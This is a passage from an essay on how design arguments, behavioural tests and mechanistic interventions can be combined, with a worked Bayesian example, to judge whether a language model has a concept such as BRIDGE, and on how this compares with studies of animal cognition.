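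Researchers who discover an internal state also need evidence from design to establish what the state is about. Grzankowski uses an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and completes a circuit that turns on the boiler. According to Dretske, the strip represents the temperature because an engineer gave it the job of responding to the temperature. An identical strip on a scrapheap would bend in the same way but would have no such job. Grzankowski thinks that learning can give a state a job without an engineer choosing it. If so, a researcher who finds a state that responds to talk of bridges needs to know how training produced it before saying that it represents bridges.

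### Combining the evidence

We can use Bayes' theorem to combine design, behavioural and mechanistic evidence. Suppose a model answers questions about bridges well, and we consider three explanations: it has stored its replies, it uses many separate heuristics, or it has one shared representation of bridges. We assume that the model works in only one of these ways, and the numbers here are invented.

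| Stage | Stored replies | Separate heuristics | One shared representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After the counting argument | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| After the model passes a behavioural test | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| After an intervention succeeds | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| The same, with an unreliable method | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The counting argument rules out stored replies, so the other two probabilities rise in proportion. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Here an argument from design makes it *more* likely that the model has something like a concept, because it rules out a rival explanation.

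Next, the model passes a test on unusual bridges. Suppose that it had a 0.9 chance of passing with a shared representation and a 0.6 chance with separate heuristics. The new probability of a shared representation is

(0.375 × 0.9) / (0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.6) ≈ 0.47

The test has raised the probability of a shared representation, but heuristics are still slightly more likely. Researchers then change the state they think represents bridges, and the model's answers to many kinds of question change as predicted. If this result had a 0.7 chance with a shared representation and only a 0.1 chance without one, the probability of a shared representation rises to 0.86. If the method gives false positives half the time, it rises only to 0.56, so comparisons with random baselines matter a lot.

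A researcher can reach a false positive rate of 0.5 by trying only a few directions and reporting the best. Suppose each direction has a one in ten chance of appearing to work when it shouldn't. If she tries seven and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

We can treat a failed search in the same way. Suppose a method finds a shared representation 30% of the time when one exists, and has a false positive rate of 10%. If it finds nothing, the probability of a shared representation falls only from 0.47 to 0.41. Five independent failures would lower it to about 0.20, which supports Yetman's view that many failures are strong evidence. But if all five searches share a mistake, such as using the wrong labels, together they are little stronger evidence than a single failure.

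The example also shows the risk of treating an exclusion as certain when its premises are in doubt. Someone who is certain from the start that prediction can't produce a shared representation will give a shared representation a probability of 0, and no experiment can change their mind. Someone who gives it 5% after ruling out stored replies, but accepts the results of the behavioural test and the reliable intervention, should raise that to about 36%.

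The 0.86 is only the probability that the model has a shared representation. To infer that it has the concept BRIDGE, we also need a theory of what having a concept requires. Suppose someone is 60% sure that such a representation is enough for having the concept, and thinks that separate heuristics never are. They should then give the model a 0.86 × 0.6 ≈ 0.52 chance of having BRIDGE. Better experiments could raise the 0.86 but not the 0.6. A philosopher who thinks the concept requires perceptual contact with bridges could accept all the experimental results and still replace the 0.6 with a number close to zero for a text-only model.

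### The comparison with animals

Nobody wrote a crow's learning algorithm or chose everything it would see, so researchers who study concepts in animals have no specification they could use to rule out a concept in advance. They rely on behaviour and on what they know about brains and evolution.

Grzankowski argues that we rely heavily on this background knowledge. If a crow bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle, it might just be going through a fixed routine. We take seriously the idea that it is acting intelligently partly because crows and people share an evolutionary history and their brains work in some similar ways. When a child passes a test of whether she understands that someone else has a false belief, we have even better reasons to think she passes it the way adults do. We have no such reasons for a language model, which runs on silicon and has learned from much of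 the internet.

A test that works on children may therefore mislead us about a model. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman then showed that models did much worse after small changes to the stories, although the tasks still required reasoning about false beliefs. The original tasks were almost certainly in GPT-3's training data, a problem that doesn't arise in experiments on crows.

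Behaviour can still settle some questions about animals without anyone examining their brains. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping his hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2. Investigators tested him with and without blinkers, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answers. Hans succeeded only when the questioner knew, and the investigators found that he was responding to people's unintended movements. It helped that they could guess which cues a horse might use and remove them one at a time. A model trained on a large part of the internet has far more cues available, many of which would not occur to a person.

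One great advantage of models as subjects is that researchers can run the same input repeatedly, changing a single state each time. They can't do this with a crow, which remembers the last trial. But the resources needed to find circuits are a problem for both models and brains. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, by Adolfi and van Rooij, proves that the difficulty remains even if scientists have a complete map of the network and can observe and change every part.

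People who think crows have concepts reached that view without finding the circuits responsible, so it would be unfair to deny that a model has a concept merely because nobody has found the circuit for it. A sceptic can reply that we have independent reasons to expect crows to think somewhat as we do. But those reasons are indirect evidence about mechanisms, and researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the mechanisms directly.
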